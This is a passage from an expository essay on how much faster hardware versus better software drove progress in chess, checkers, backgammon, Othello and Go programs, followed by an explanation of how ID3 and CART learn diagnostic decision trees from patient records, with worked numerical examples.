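| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 70 |
| 2.2 to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 21 |

Between a rating of 1900 and one of 3300, the gain from a doubling fell by more than nine-tenths. This is partly because a very shallow search overlooks simple threats, while a deep one has few errors left to remove. Regan also argues that ratings have a ceiling. If a strong program could draw one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would score 5%, and by the Elo formula the perfect player could be at most 511 points ahead. That maximum lead would be smaller if the program could draw more often.

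Between ratings of 1900 and 2700, Stockfish gained about three times as much from a doubling of speed as Belle did. The difference in pruning may explain this. Doubling the speed adds more than one ply of search depth when the effective branching factor is below 2, but only about 0.4 of a ply at Belle's 5.5. The two programs could therefore have gained about the same amount per ply, even though Stockfish got far more plies from the same increase in speed.

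Playing a program against itself also makes rating differences look larger than they are against other opponents. Both copies have the same evaluation function and blind spots, and the deeper copy examines everything the shallower one does plus another ply, so nothing offsets its advantage. Against a different program, an extra ply helps less in games that depend on how the two programs score positions. In Hippke's figures, Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 when versions of Stockfish played each other, but only 379 points stronger, or 60% as much, on a rating list with many different programs. If the same ratio held for Belle, its gain of 217 points per ply would fall to about 130.

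### Estimates of hardware's share

In 1991, David Levy, a chess master, and Newborn made the highest estimate of hardware's contribution. They judged that a machine had to become six times faster to search one ply deeper. They found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs' ratings rose by about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware had added. Thompson had measured about the same gain per ply with the software held constant, so faster machines seemed to account for all of the improvement. Grace points out that this implies roughly zero software progress in 11 years, which she finds implausible. The best programs had also passed a rating of 2000 by then, and Thompson's results suggested smaller gains per ply above that level.

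Grace estimates that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware accounted for about half of the gain. She describes the evidence for hardware's share as very noisy. In 2008, for example, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps a rating list, moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and 64-bit software. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. After subtracting typical gains for the extra cores and the 64-bit software, Grace was left with 0 to 30 points for the doubled speed, compared with chess programmers' rule of thumb of 60.

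The result depends on which of those figures is used. According to a team led by Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the speed of chess programs grew by 38% a year, or slightly less than half a doubling. At 60 points per doubling, that growth accounts for 28 of Grace's 50 points a year, or 56%. The share falls to 28% at 30 points per doubling and rises to 93% at Newborn's 100 points.

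VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, reports that Hyatt ran the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty, his successor to Cray Blitz, on the same hardware. The later version was 360 points stronger. Machines had become about 1,000 times faster over that period, which is about ten doublings, and in Hyatt's tests each doubling added about 80 points. Hardware should therefore have added about 800 points, or about two-thirds of the total gain.

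Hyatt did not believe that Crafty had really improved by more than 1,100 points in 15 years, but he trusted the ratio. The example at the start of this section suggests one way such a total could be too high. The new program adds 300 points on the new machine, and the new machine adds 450 points with the new program. The sum is 750 points, but the real gain is 600, because the 150 points that require both changes are counted twice. If Hyatt measured the value of speed with a recent version of Crafty, his total has the same flaw. Ten equal steps of 80 points also assume no diminishing returns.

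Hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021 in very fast games. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times faster than one from 2013. That extra speed gained Stockfish 3 about 189 rating points, which is 50% of the gap between the two versions on the rating list, or 30% of the gap in self-play. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13.

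### What 88% of the variation means

The best-known estimate comes from Thompson and colleagues. They plotted the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of positions examined per second, and fitted a straight line. A tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

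Faster machines did not necessarily cause 88% of the progress. Machines and programs improved together over time, so a line fitted to computing power alone will include much of what better software contributed. Suppose that machines become ten times faster every decade, and that in each decade speed adds 120 rating points and better methods add another 120. Ratings then rise by 240 points with every tenfold increase in speed. Computing power explains 100% of the variation, yet it caused only half of the gain.

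Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this. They credit computing power together with the new algorithms needed to use it, and leave the other 12% to factors such as algorithmic improvements that do not depend on computing power. To argue that speed causes strength, they point to engineers' experiments and to the large sums that teams paid for faster machines. Those are good reasons to think that speed matters, but they cannot separate its contribution from that of software improvements made at the same time.

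Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware. A quicker way to generate moves lets a program examine more positions on the same machine, and the method counts the improvement as computing power. Belle's special circuits count as computing power too, although they were a new design. A richer evaluation function takes longer to calculate, so it makes the machine look slower. Better pruning does not raise the number of positions per second, even when it adds several plies.

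### Modern programs on the machines of the 1990s

Another way to measure software progress is to estimate how well a modern program would have played on an old machine. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994. To play at that level, it needed between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing power that older programs needed. The gap narrowed on even slower machines, because no program can play well when it can examine very few positions.

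Hippke's revised test the next year dated machines by how fast they ran Stockfish instead of by general processor speed. That moved the date at which Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a PC to 1997. Programs running on the PCs of their own time reached his level only around 2006, so better software would have saved about ten years. The dating is rough, since Hippke allowed for an error of a factor of a few in the speed of older machines. Stockfish also ran with more memory than most old machines had, which helped it, but it was not tuned for them, which hurt it. Its rating comes from games against other programs, so it is not directly comparable with human ratings.

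Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2802 when searching 68,000 positions per move and 2977 when searching 137,000. Deep Blue played at a similar level but examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, roughly 200,000 times as many. The two programs do different amounts of work per position, and their ratings come from different groups of opponents, but neither difference could plausibly explain more than a small part of that ratio.

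Christiano had suggested Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995, as the old program for such a comparison, and later worked out an answer from Hippke's results. A team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power if it had modern software, or for far less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware. By this measure, hardware progress was several times more important. But software matters more for reaching the level of 2015, because no realistic amount of computing power would get the old program there. So the division of credit also depends on the target level of play.

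Regan cites a more direct contest from 2014, in which a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware 50 times faster. Over that decade, better software added more playing strength than a fiftyfold increase in speed.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Period | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Newborn, reported by Grace | 1978 to 1989 | Nearly all |
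| Thompson and colleagues | 1957 to 2019 | 88% of the variation, including some software |
| Hyatt, reported by VandeWettering | 1995 to 2010 | About two-thirds |
| Grace | About four decades to 2013 | About half |
| Hippke | 2013 to 2021 | 30% to 50% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Among the three studies of short periods, hardware's share of the gain falls from nearly all in the earliest to less than half in the latest. This would be expected if each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points to stronger programs. Software's share would also have risen as more programs used heuristics that search low-ranked moves less deeply, which happened mainly after 2000.

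The methods also differ. Levy and Newborn and Thompson and colleagues used the ratings of programs on the machines of their day. In the invented example, those ratings are only the 2000 and the 2600. Hyatt ran both versions of Crafty on the same hardware, and Hippke tested a new program, Stockfish 8, on old machines. If software and hardware reinforce each other, these comparisons should give different answers even when every measurement is accurate.

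Programmers add to the difference by tuning their programs to the machines they have. Hippke says Stockfish's developers test changes in fast games, searching a few million positions per move, and believes nobody tries to improve its play at much lower numbers. Programmers in the 1980s likewise had no reason to prepare for millions of positions per move. A program therefore plays below its potential on hardware from the wrong generation, whether too slow or too fast.

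### Which estimates apply to 1970 to 2000

Only Levy and Newborn's estimate falls wholly within the period. Hyatt's overlaps with it for five years, and Hippke's comparison of two versions of Stockfish doesn't overlap with it. The tests of Stockfish 8 on old machines show how much better the programs of the 1990s could have been, but give little evidence of how much software had improved since 1970. The estimates by Grace and by Thompson and colleagues combine the period with later years. The closest to a controlled test at the time was the move of Chess 4.5 to a faster computer in 1976, which covered only five games.

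We can still make a rough calculation for the period from the speeds of the leading machines and Regan's later estimates of their strength. This requires assuming how many rating points a given increase in speed adds. Levy and Newborn give 200 points for each sixfold increase. Deep Blue's designers planned their machine using a figure that Thompson and colleagues quote as 200 points for each tenfold increase. The third row uses 60% of Levy and Newborn's figure, in case self-play inflated it as much as it did for Stockfish.

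| | Chess 4.7 (1978) to Deep Thought (1988) | Chess 4.7 to Deep Blue (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in speed | 194-fold | 35,000-fold |
| Expected gain at 200 points per sixfold increase | 590 | 1,170 |
| Expected gain at 200 points per tenfold increase | 460 | 910 |
| Expected gain at 120 points per sixfold increase | 350 | 700 |
| Gain by Regan's estimates | 660 | 730 |

For the first ten years, speed accounts for between 53% and 89% of the gain. For the whole period to 1997, it accounts for 96% at the lowest value and more than 100% at the others. Shares above 100% suggest that speed was worth less at the top or that the estimates of strength are off, which Regan's margins of several hundred points allow. Still, the increase in speed was large enough to produce most of the improvement in the record machines.

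A result from 1995 suggests that software mattered too. Fritz won the world computer championship that year, finishing ahead of a forerunner of Deep Blue that ran on far faster hardware and, according to Regan, scored 3.5 points out of 5. Five games prove little about average strength, but they show that a commercial program could compete with a much faster machine before the match that made Deep Blue famous.

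The calculation also attributes the whole gain from extra speed to hardware, though part of it depended on earlier ideas. Without alpha-beta pruning, the same increase in speed after 1978 would have added only about half as many plies.

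## What besides deeper search improved game programs?

A game program can play better without looking further ahead. It can look up positions that people or machines analysed in advance, and it can score the positions it reaches more accurately. Chess programs did both, but other games show the effects more clearly.

### Opening books and game records

An opening book stores positions from early in a game, with a good move for each. Programmers copied many of these moves from published play, so they count as data. Deep Blue also had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. Campbell and colleagues describe how the machine gave a bonus to moves that strong players had preferred in the same position, then searched as usual.

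Checkers shows how much an opening book could matter. In 1992 Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta, played a title match against Marion Tinsley, who had lost only five games since 1950. Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws, and mistakes in the opening caused three of Chinook's four losses. For the rematch the team obtained a book 12 times larger, which the programmer Martin Bryant had compiled largely from the published literature. Chinook spent several months searching every position in it to at least 19 plies, and the team corrected several hundred entries.

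By the late 1990s a program could extend its own opening book. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes how the Othello program Logistello did this. Logistello stored the games it knew as a tree and labelled the end of each line with the result. At every position, it added the most promising move that nobody had yet played, with a score from its own search. It then worked backwards through the tree by the minimax rule. After a loss, it could find the best place to play differently next time.

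### Endgame tables

An endgame table gives the exact result, with best play, of every position with a certain number of pieces. A computer builds it by working backwards from positions where the game is over. The same method works for a simple game in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces an empty pile has lost. Piles of one and two are wins for the player to move, who can empty them. A pile of three is a loss, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. By the same reasoning, four and five are wins and six is a loss.

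For checkers the procedure is:

1. Mark as lost every position in which the player to move has no pieces or no legal move.
2. Mark as won every position from which some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark as lost every position from which all moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they mark nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

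Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the computer has to finish the smaller tables first. In 1991 Chinook had results for all positions with up to six pieces. According to the team's abstract for *Reviving the Game of Checkers* (1991), knowledge was the program's weak point, but the tables went a long way toward making up for it. The tables covered about 40 billion positions in 1992 and 148 billion in 1994. By 1996 the team had finished all positions with up to eight pieces, 440 billion in total.

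*Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) estimates that checkers has 5 × 10^20 positions, and Chinook's endgame tables covered less than one in a billion of them. The tables helped so much because Chinook's search reached them early. In most games, it could determine the final result within the first ten moves. The grandmaster Don Lafferty once steered for an ending he believed was a draw, but the tables already listed it as a win for Chinook.

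Although a program looks up an endgame table during play, the table is a product of search rather than data, because the computer derived all its results in advance from the rules. More computing power and storage make the table larger, but more expert games add nothing to it. The published lines in an opening book are different, because they contain human discoveries that the program might not have made for itself.

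Chinook's team also used stored search results to improve the evaluation function. About half of the program's worst scoring errors involved one tactic, in which a player gives up one piece and captures two. Searching for the tactic in every position would have taken too long, so the team had a program test 8 million simplified cases in advance and store a yes or no for each, which took one megabyte. Together with some extra patterns, this removed about three-quarters of the major errors.

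Faster machines also helped. Chinook's 1994 computer had twice as many processors as its 1992 one, each five times faster, which let it search at least two plies deeper. Needing ten times the speed to search two more plies implies an effective branching factor of about 3.2, close to what ideal alpha-beta pruning would give in checkers, where a typical position has 8 to 10 legal moves. But the team's experiments suggested that Chinook would gain little from searching deeper still, and that further improvement had to come from knowledge.

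Chinook lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but only 1 of 196 in 1994 and 1995. Its opening book, endgame tables, evaluation function and hardware had all improved in between, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show whether Chinook had overtaken Tinsley, because he fell ill and resigned the 1994 rematch after six draws.

### Learning to score backgammon positions

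Backgammon programs could not search deeply because each ply has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves per roll, or roughly 420 continuations. Without pruning, the 35,000-fold increase in speed from Chess 4.7 to Deep Blue would have added only 1.7 plies to a backgammon search. Backgammon programs therefore depended on their evaluation functions.

Berliner had tried to replace search with knowledge in his chess program CAPS-II, and the approach worked better in backgammon. In 1979 his program BKG 9.8 won a short match against the world backgammon champion, though dice can decide a short match. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports a later estimate by Bill Robertie, a former world champion, that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players, where a plain win at the basic stake is worth one point.

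Gerald Tesauro of IBM replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights. The first version, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert backgammon games and used some hand-made descriptions of important features. It won the 1989 Computer Olympiad but played only at a strong intermediate level. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself, using temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton had published in 1988.

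The idea is to treat each new estimate as a correction to the earlier ones. Let Y(t) be the program's estimate, at step t of a game, of its chance of winning. After each step the program changes its weights w by

Δw = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × [g(t) + λ g(t−1) + λ² g(t−2) + …]

Here α is a small number that sets the learning speed, and g(t) measures how much the estimate at step t would change with each weight. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

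Suppose a player passes through positions A, B and C, with estimated chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and then wins, which counts as 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each position have its own weight, equal to its estimate. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the corrections are:

| Step | Change in the estimate | Correction to A | Correction to B | Correction to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.1 | +0.010 | – | – |
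| B to C | +0.2 | +0.010 | +0.020 | – |
| C to the win | +0.2 | +0.005 | +0.010 | +0.020 |
| Estimate afterwards | | 0.525 | 0.630 | 0.820 |

If λ were 0, only the difference between A's estimate and B's would affect A's estimate, which would rise to 0.51. If λ were 1, the three corrections to A's estimate would add up to a tenth of the distance between 0.5 and the final result, and the estimate would rise to 0.55. Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, far too many to give each its own weight. In TD-Gammon all positions share the network's weights, so correcting the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for similar ones.

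The network started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. But a version given only the positions of the pieces eventually matched Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, and later some look-ahead. The table combines Tesauro's account with figures from *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

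| Version | Training games | Look-ahead in plies | Result against experts | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 0.0 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 1 | – | – |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 | −13 points in 51 games | −0.25 |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 | −7 points in 38 games | −0.18 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 2 | −1 point in 40 games | −0.03 |
| TD-Gammon 3.0 | 1,500,000 | 3 | +6 points in 20 games | +0.30 |

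A few dozen games with dice prove little about a program's skill. Rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results, are better evidence. For three opening rolls, experts had for 30 years preferred a bold move that left a piece exposed. A different move did better in TD-Gammon's rollouts, and within a few years nearly all tournament players had switched to it. According to the abstract of *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the program's judgement without look-ahead was comparable to that of human experts, and with shallow look-ahead it played better than the best of them.

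More training games and deeper search both clearly contributed to the later versions, but the match results cannot separate their effects because both increased between versions 1.0 and 2.0. The first improvement is easier to attribute, because Tesauro (1992) found in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that self-taught networks surpassed comparable networks trained on a very large set of expert examples. Self-play also removed the limit on data, since the program could use computing power to generate as many training games as it needed.

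It is less certain that the learning rule itself deserves the credit. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair replaced it with a much cruder method. They made small random changes to a copy of a network, played the copy against the original, and moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's if the copy won clearly. Their best players won about 45% of games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair believed this was about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, although Tesauro partly disagreed. They gave most of the credit to self-play and to backgammon itself. The dice force the program into varied positions, and each side usually keeps at least about a 15% chance of winning until the opposing pieces have passed each other, so the program can still learn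 from most moves.

Results in other games support the view that how well learning works depends on the game. Leouski (1995), in *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello*, used temporal-difference learning and self-play to train a network that reached only an intermediate level. In checkers, Chinook's team tried several automatic ways of setting evaluation weights and found none could compete with tuning by hand.

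### Othello: learned scores and deep search together

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over the opposing discs they enclose. Two strong programs of the 1980s, Rosenbloom's IAGO and Lee and Mahajan's BILL, stored precomputed scores for every arrangement of discs along an edge. With three possible states per square, an edge of eight squares has 3^8, or 6,561, arrangements. Buro's Logistello extended this to diagonals, corners and inner rows, and learned the scores from data. It evaluated a position by looking up 47 scores and adding them. Buro fitted about 1.2 million scores to several million positions from games the program had played against itself.

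Buro's comparison with Logistello's previous evaluation function isolates the value of a better method unusually well, because both functions used the same patterns and training positions. The older function estimated the value of each arrangement separately, while the new one fitted the values together to account for overlap between arrangements. Each figure below is the older version's share of wins in a 140-game match.

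| New version's depth in plies | Old version at the same depth | Old version one ply deeper | Old version two plies deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 59% | 83% |
| 5 | 34% | 50% | 61% |
| 9 | 32% | 38% | 54% |

In Othello, the better statistical fit was worth one extra ply at a search depth of five plies. At nine plies it was worth nearly two, which Buro equates to a machine about ten times faster. HiTech's chess knowledge also became more valuable with depth, but the Othello improvement came from statistics alone, with no new data or knowledge of the game.

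Buro used statistics to reduce search as well. A shallow search usually predicts the result of a deeper one, so Logistello first searched four plies and used past examples to estimate the probable result of an eight-ply search. If the estimate was clearly too good or too bad to affect the choice of move, it skipped the deeper search. A refined version, Multi-ProbCut, played as well as full-width search when given a twenty-fifth of the time. If that gain and the gain from better scoring multiply, they were equivalent to using a machine 250 times faster. But the gains may overlap, because the shortcut works only with a good evaluation function.

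In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory, Logistello beat the Othello world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none. It ran on an ordinary PC and examined 160,000 positions per second, while Deep Blue averaged about 800 times as many.

### Go before and after 2000

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. The first two moves can produce about 130,000 positions, compared with 400 in chess. TD-Gammon had succeeded despite a large number of possible moves, but Go programs also lacked a good evaluation function. Counting stones means little mid-game, because the value of a group depends on whether it can survive, which may take many moves to settle. Buro wrote in 2000 that amateurs could still beat the best programs easily.

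Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, where a stone is one extra piece that the weaker player places on the board before the game. In a yearly challenge that ran until 2000, the best program played talented young trainees. The handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point stayed the same for three years.

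Grace attributes about half of the overall gain in Go to hardware. But the tests behind that figure used programs from 2008 to 2011, which gained around 100 Elo points from each doubling of computing power, with smaller gains at higher levels. Those programs used a newer method, Monte Carlo tree search, so the tests do not show how much the Go programs of the 1990s gained from faster machines.

Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed computer Go from 2006, avoids the need to score an unfinished position. The program repeats three steps thousands of times:

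1. From the current position, it follows the moves that have won most often so far, while still giving some chances to moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, it plays the game to the end with random or nearly random moves.
3. It counts the final score, which is easy on a full board, and adds the win or loss to the record of every move along the path.

If one move has led to 550 wins in 1,000 of these games and another to 480, the program spends more of its remaining time on the first. Thompson and colleagues report that programs using this method reached the rank of an advanced amateur on a small nine-by-nine Go board. In 2016 AlphaGo combined the tree search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

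Thompson and colleagues also compared Go programs' ratings with the computing power they used. The comparison starts in 1990 because earlier data on computing power were too scarce, and most of the progress in it came after 2000. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as the 242 they found in chess. But Go programs with similar computing power differed much more in strength than chess programs did. Computing power explained only 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess, and the typical error of the fitted line was 396 points, compared with 180. A new method arriving partway through the record would produce that pattern, although uneven data could contribute to it.

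### Where deeper search paid

Across these games, deeper search helped where a program could score positions quickly and reasonably well. A chess program could play fairly well by counting pieces, and a checkers program could search until it reached positions with known results. In Othello, more accurate scoring made each extra ply of search more useful, so learning and search reinforced each other. Backgammon and Go needed a new way to judge positions before faster machines could help much. Of the two, only backgammon got one before 2000, although the same generation of computers was available for both.

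The new methods also resembled earlier ones. Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its weights by comparing successive estimates, but it used only a simple weighted sum. Tesauro applied the idea to a neural network and hundreds of thousands of games. Monte Carlo tree search resembles the backgammon rollouts of the early 1990s, which usually took several hours of computer time for a single move. The main addition in Monte Carlo tree search was to use the results of earlier playouts to choose which moves to explore next.

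## How does a program learn a diagnostic decision tree from patient records?

Builders of diagnostic programs, like builders of backgammon programs, could write down an expert's judgement or have the program learn from examples. Around 1970, diagnostic flowcharts and rules came mostly from specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, used several hundred if-then rules of this kind. Under one rule, a rod-shaped organism that doesn't hold a standard laboratory stain and grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6 on a scale up to 1.

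Specialists could supply only a few such rules per working day, and Quinlan notes that Edward Feigenbaum, a leading expert-systems researcher at Stanford, called this the "bottleneck" problem. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Feigenbaum recalled a lung disease program with 400 rules drawn from about 215 cases, in each of which a doctor had explained the diagnosis. Peter Friedland, another pioneer, said that the same cases labelled only with the condition would not have been enough. Feigenbaum compared the explained cases to a gold bar and modern labelled examples to gold dust, of which a program might need 100,000 grains.

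Tree-learning programs learn from patient records. In the heart-attack study, the program received only 19 measurements and the outcome for each of 215 patients. That was enough to produce a tree with three questions and two possible conclusions, which is much smaller than a set of 400 rules.

### Choosing the questions

Quinlan wrote ID3 in the late 1970s. It builds a tree as follows:

1. If all the cases belong to the same class, stop and name that class.
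2. Otherwise, calculate for each available question how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the class.
3. Ask the question with the largest reduction and divide the cases by their answers.
4. Repeat the procedure for each group separately.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from the information theory of Claude Shannon, the designer of the first chess program described above. If a share p of the patients in a group are ill, the group's entropy in bits is

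H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a group of patients is 1 when half of them are ill and 0 when all or none are. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy of the groups it creates, weighted by group size.

If 8 of 16 patients are ill, the entropy is 1 bit at the start. The program can split the patients by fever or by rash.

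| Question | Ill if the answer is yes | Ill if the answer is no | Entropy of the two groups | Weighted average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.811 and 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Rash | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0 and 0.918 | 0.689 | 0.311 |

The program uses the rash as its first question because the answer settles four cases completely and leaves only twelve to sort out. Counting mistakes would not have distinguished the two questions, since a program that stopped after either one and assigned each group its majority diagnosis would misclassify four patients.

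Some early programs counted cases in this way. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) describes THAID, a 1972 statistical program that chose the question with the most cases in the majority classes. On these 16 patients, its rule gives a tie, 12 against 12. According to Nilsson, Quinlan's original ID3 also used a measure related to accuracy, and Quinlan later switched to information gain.

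Suppose two of the four patients with a rash also have a fever. That leaves six with a fever among the twelve without a rash. Four of those six are ill, and the six without a fever are all well. Among these twelve patients, fever has a gain of 0.459 bits, more than twice its gain at the start, so the program uses fever as its next question. With two questions, the tree now classifies 14 of the 16 patients correctly, and the two mistakes are healthy patients with a fever.

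ID3 never reconsiders an earlier question, which keeps the computation small but means it can miss a better tree. Quinlan found that the work grows in proportion to the number of cases, the number of recorded attributes and the number of questions in the tree. With 30,000 cases, 50 attributes and 150 questions, one pass takes at most 225 million look-ups. Doubling the number of patients roughly doubles the work for a tree of the same size, whereas a chess program with near-ideal pruning does about six times as much work to search one ply deeper. Computing power therefore limited tree learning much less than it limited chess.

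### From chess endgames to patient records

ID3 began with a chess problem rather than a medical one. Donald Michie, an AI researcher visiting Stanford, had set the task of predicting whether the side with a knight would lose an endgame against a rook within a fixed number of plies, given features of the position. Quinlan started by recoding CLS, the Concept Learning System that his former supervisor, the psychologist Earl Hunt, had developed in the 1960s. To handle 29,000 positions, an enormous number at the time, he had ID3 build a tree from a random sample, test it on the rest, add some of the positions it got wrong to the sample, and build a new tree. Nilsson reports that from 25 features of 29,236 positions, ID3 produced a tree with 393 nodes (questions and conclusions together) whose predictions were 99.74% correct.

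Patient records are less reliable than endgame data, because a computer can work out the right answer to an endgame from the rules. Blood tests give false readings, doctors disagree about whether a patient has a medium or heavy build, and some of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. A program that keeps dividing the cases until each group has only one diagnosis will overfit, adding questions just to account for the errors. In a 14-case example of Quinlan's, one wrong class label increased the smallest tree that fitted all the cases from 8 nodes to 12.

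Even a completely irrelevant attribute will usually show a small information gain by chance. By 1986 Quinlan had added a statistical check, which allowed a question only if chance was a very unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups. The check adds up

χ² = Σ (actual number − expected number)² / expected number

over the ill and the healthy patients in each group. If the rash had nothing to do with the illness, the four patients with a rash should include two who are ill, and the other twelve should include six. The actual numbers are four and four, so

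χ² = 4/2 + 4/2 + 4/6 + 4/6 = 5.33

At the 99% confidence level that Quinlan gives as an example, the threshold is 6.63, so the program would leave the question about the rash out of the tree. With 32 patients in the same proportions, χ² doubles to 10.67 and the program would include it. The same method can therefore include more questions when there are more records. The test is only approximate for groups as small as these.

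Quinlan also measured the effect of errors by replacing values at random in a chess task with 551 cases. Replacing 5% of the values in the most sensitive attribute led to wrong answers in 1.3% of cases. Doing the same to the class labels led to wrong answers in 2.6% of cases, and doing it to all 39 attributes at once led to wrong answers in 11.9%. At high error rates, a tree learned from accurate records did worse on inaccurate cases than a tree learned from records as inaccurate as those cases. If a hospital's everyday measurements are unreliable, correcting the measurements only in the training records can therefore make the program worse.

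### Growing the tree too large, then pruning it

A check before each question can also stop the program too early. Suppose patients have an illness exactly when one of two tests is positive and the other is negative. If all four combinations of results are equally common, half the patients are ill whatever result either test gives, so each test alone has a gain of zero. The two tests together give a perfect diagnosis, but a program that requires a gain from every question will never find it.

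In 1984 Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published a different solution in their book on CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees. CART first grows a tree that is too large, usually until every group is pure, and then prunes it by turning whole branches back into single conclusions. To decide what to cut, it charges a penalty for size:

cost = errors + α × number of conclusions

When α is zero, the largest tree is best. As α rises, the program removes the branches that prevent the fewest errors for their size.

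The 16 patients show the order. Suppose that after rash and fever, two more questions are enough to separate the last two healthy patients from the ill ones. CART then produces these candidates:

| Tree | Conclusions | Errors among the 16 | Errors added by the next cut, per conclusion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four questions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rash and fever | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rash only | 2 | 4 | 4 |
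| No questions | 1 | 8 | – |

Errors on the training cases cannot show which candidate tree is best, because the largest tree always has the fewest. CART uses cross-validation instead. It divides the records into about ten parts, grows and prunes trees on all but one, and tests them on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has served once as the test, then chooses the amount of pruning with the lowest total error. With 215 patients, each round uses about 193 for learning and 22 for testing, and the final tree can still learn from all 215. The program has to grow about eleven sets of trees instead of one, but this extra computation lets it make better use of a small collection of records.

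CART usually chooses its questions with the Gini index rather than entropy. For two classes it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

which is the chance that two random draws from a group will give patients of different classes. In the example it starts at 0.5. Asking about fever lowers it by 0.125 and asking about the rash by 0.167, so the choice is the same. The Gini index needs no logarithms, but it did not solve a problem that entropy had left open.

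### The heart-attack tree

According to the American Mathematical Society, Breiman and colleagues also treated labeling a high-risk patient low risk as 8/3 times as bad as the opposite mistake. For example, if 30 of the 100 patients in a group will die within 30 days, labeling them all low risk carries a penalty of 30 × 8, or 240, while labeling them all high risk carries a penalty of 70 × 3, or 210. The tree therefore labels the group high risk, although most of its members will survive. It does the same for any group with a death rate above 3/11, or about 27%.

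The finished tree used only three of the 19 measurements, but the other 16 may still matter medically. If two measurements rise and fall together, a tree that already uses one may leave out the other because it adds little, which Loh calls masking. CART's surrogate questions, the ones that divide the patients most similarly to the chosen question, can help detect masking. CART also uses them in place of the chosen question when a patient's measurement is missing.

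The tree is simple, but its accuracy is less certain. The American Mathematical Society rates it above every other known test, but Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, cite the same book only as evidence that the tree beat some rather complex statistical methods. On another heart problem, *Models for diagnosing chest pain* (1997) reports that CART was good at finding important signs and cut-offs but "rather disappointing" at classifying patients.

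### Awkward questions, numbers and gaps in the records

ID3's rule for choosing questions, information gain, was biased towards questions with many possible answers. Suppose the program could ask for each patient's record number. The answers would split sixteen patients into sixteen groups of one, all of them pure, and the gain would be a full bit, the highest possible. But the question would not help to diagnose the next patient. In a milder case from practice, information gain favoured a patient's age, split into nine ranges, over signs that specialists thought more relevant.

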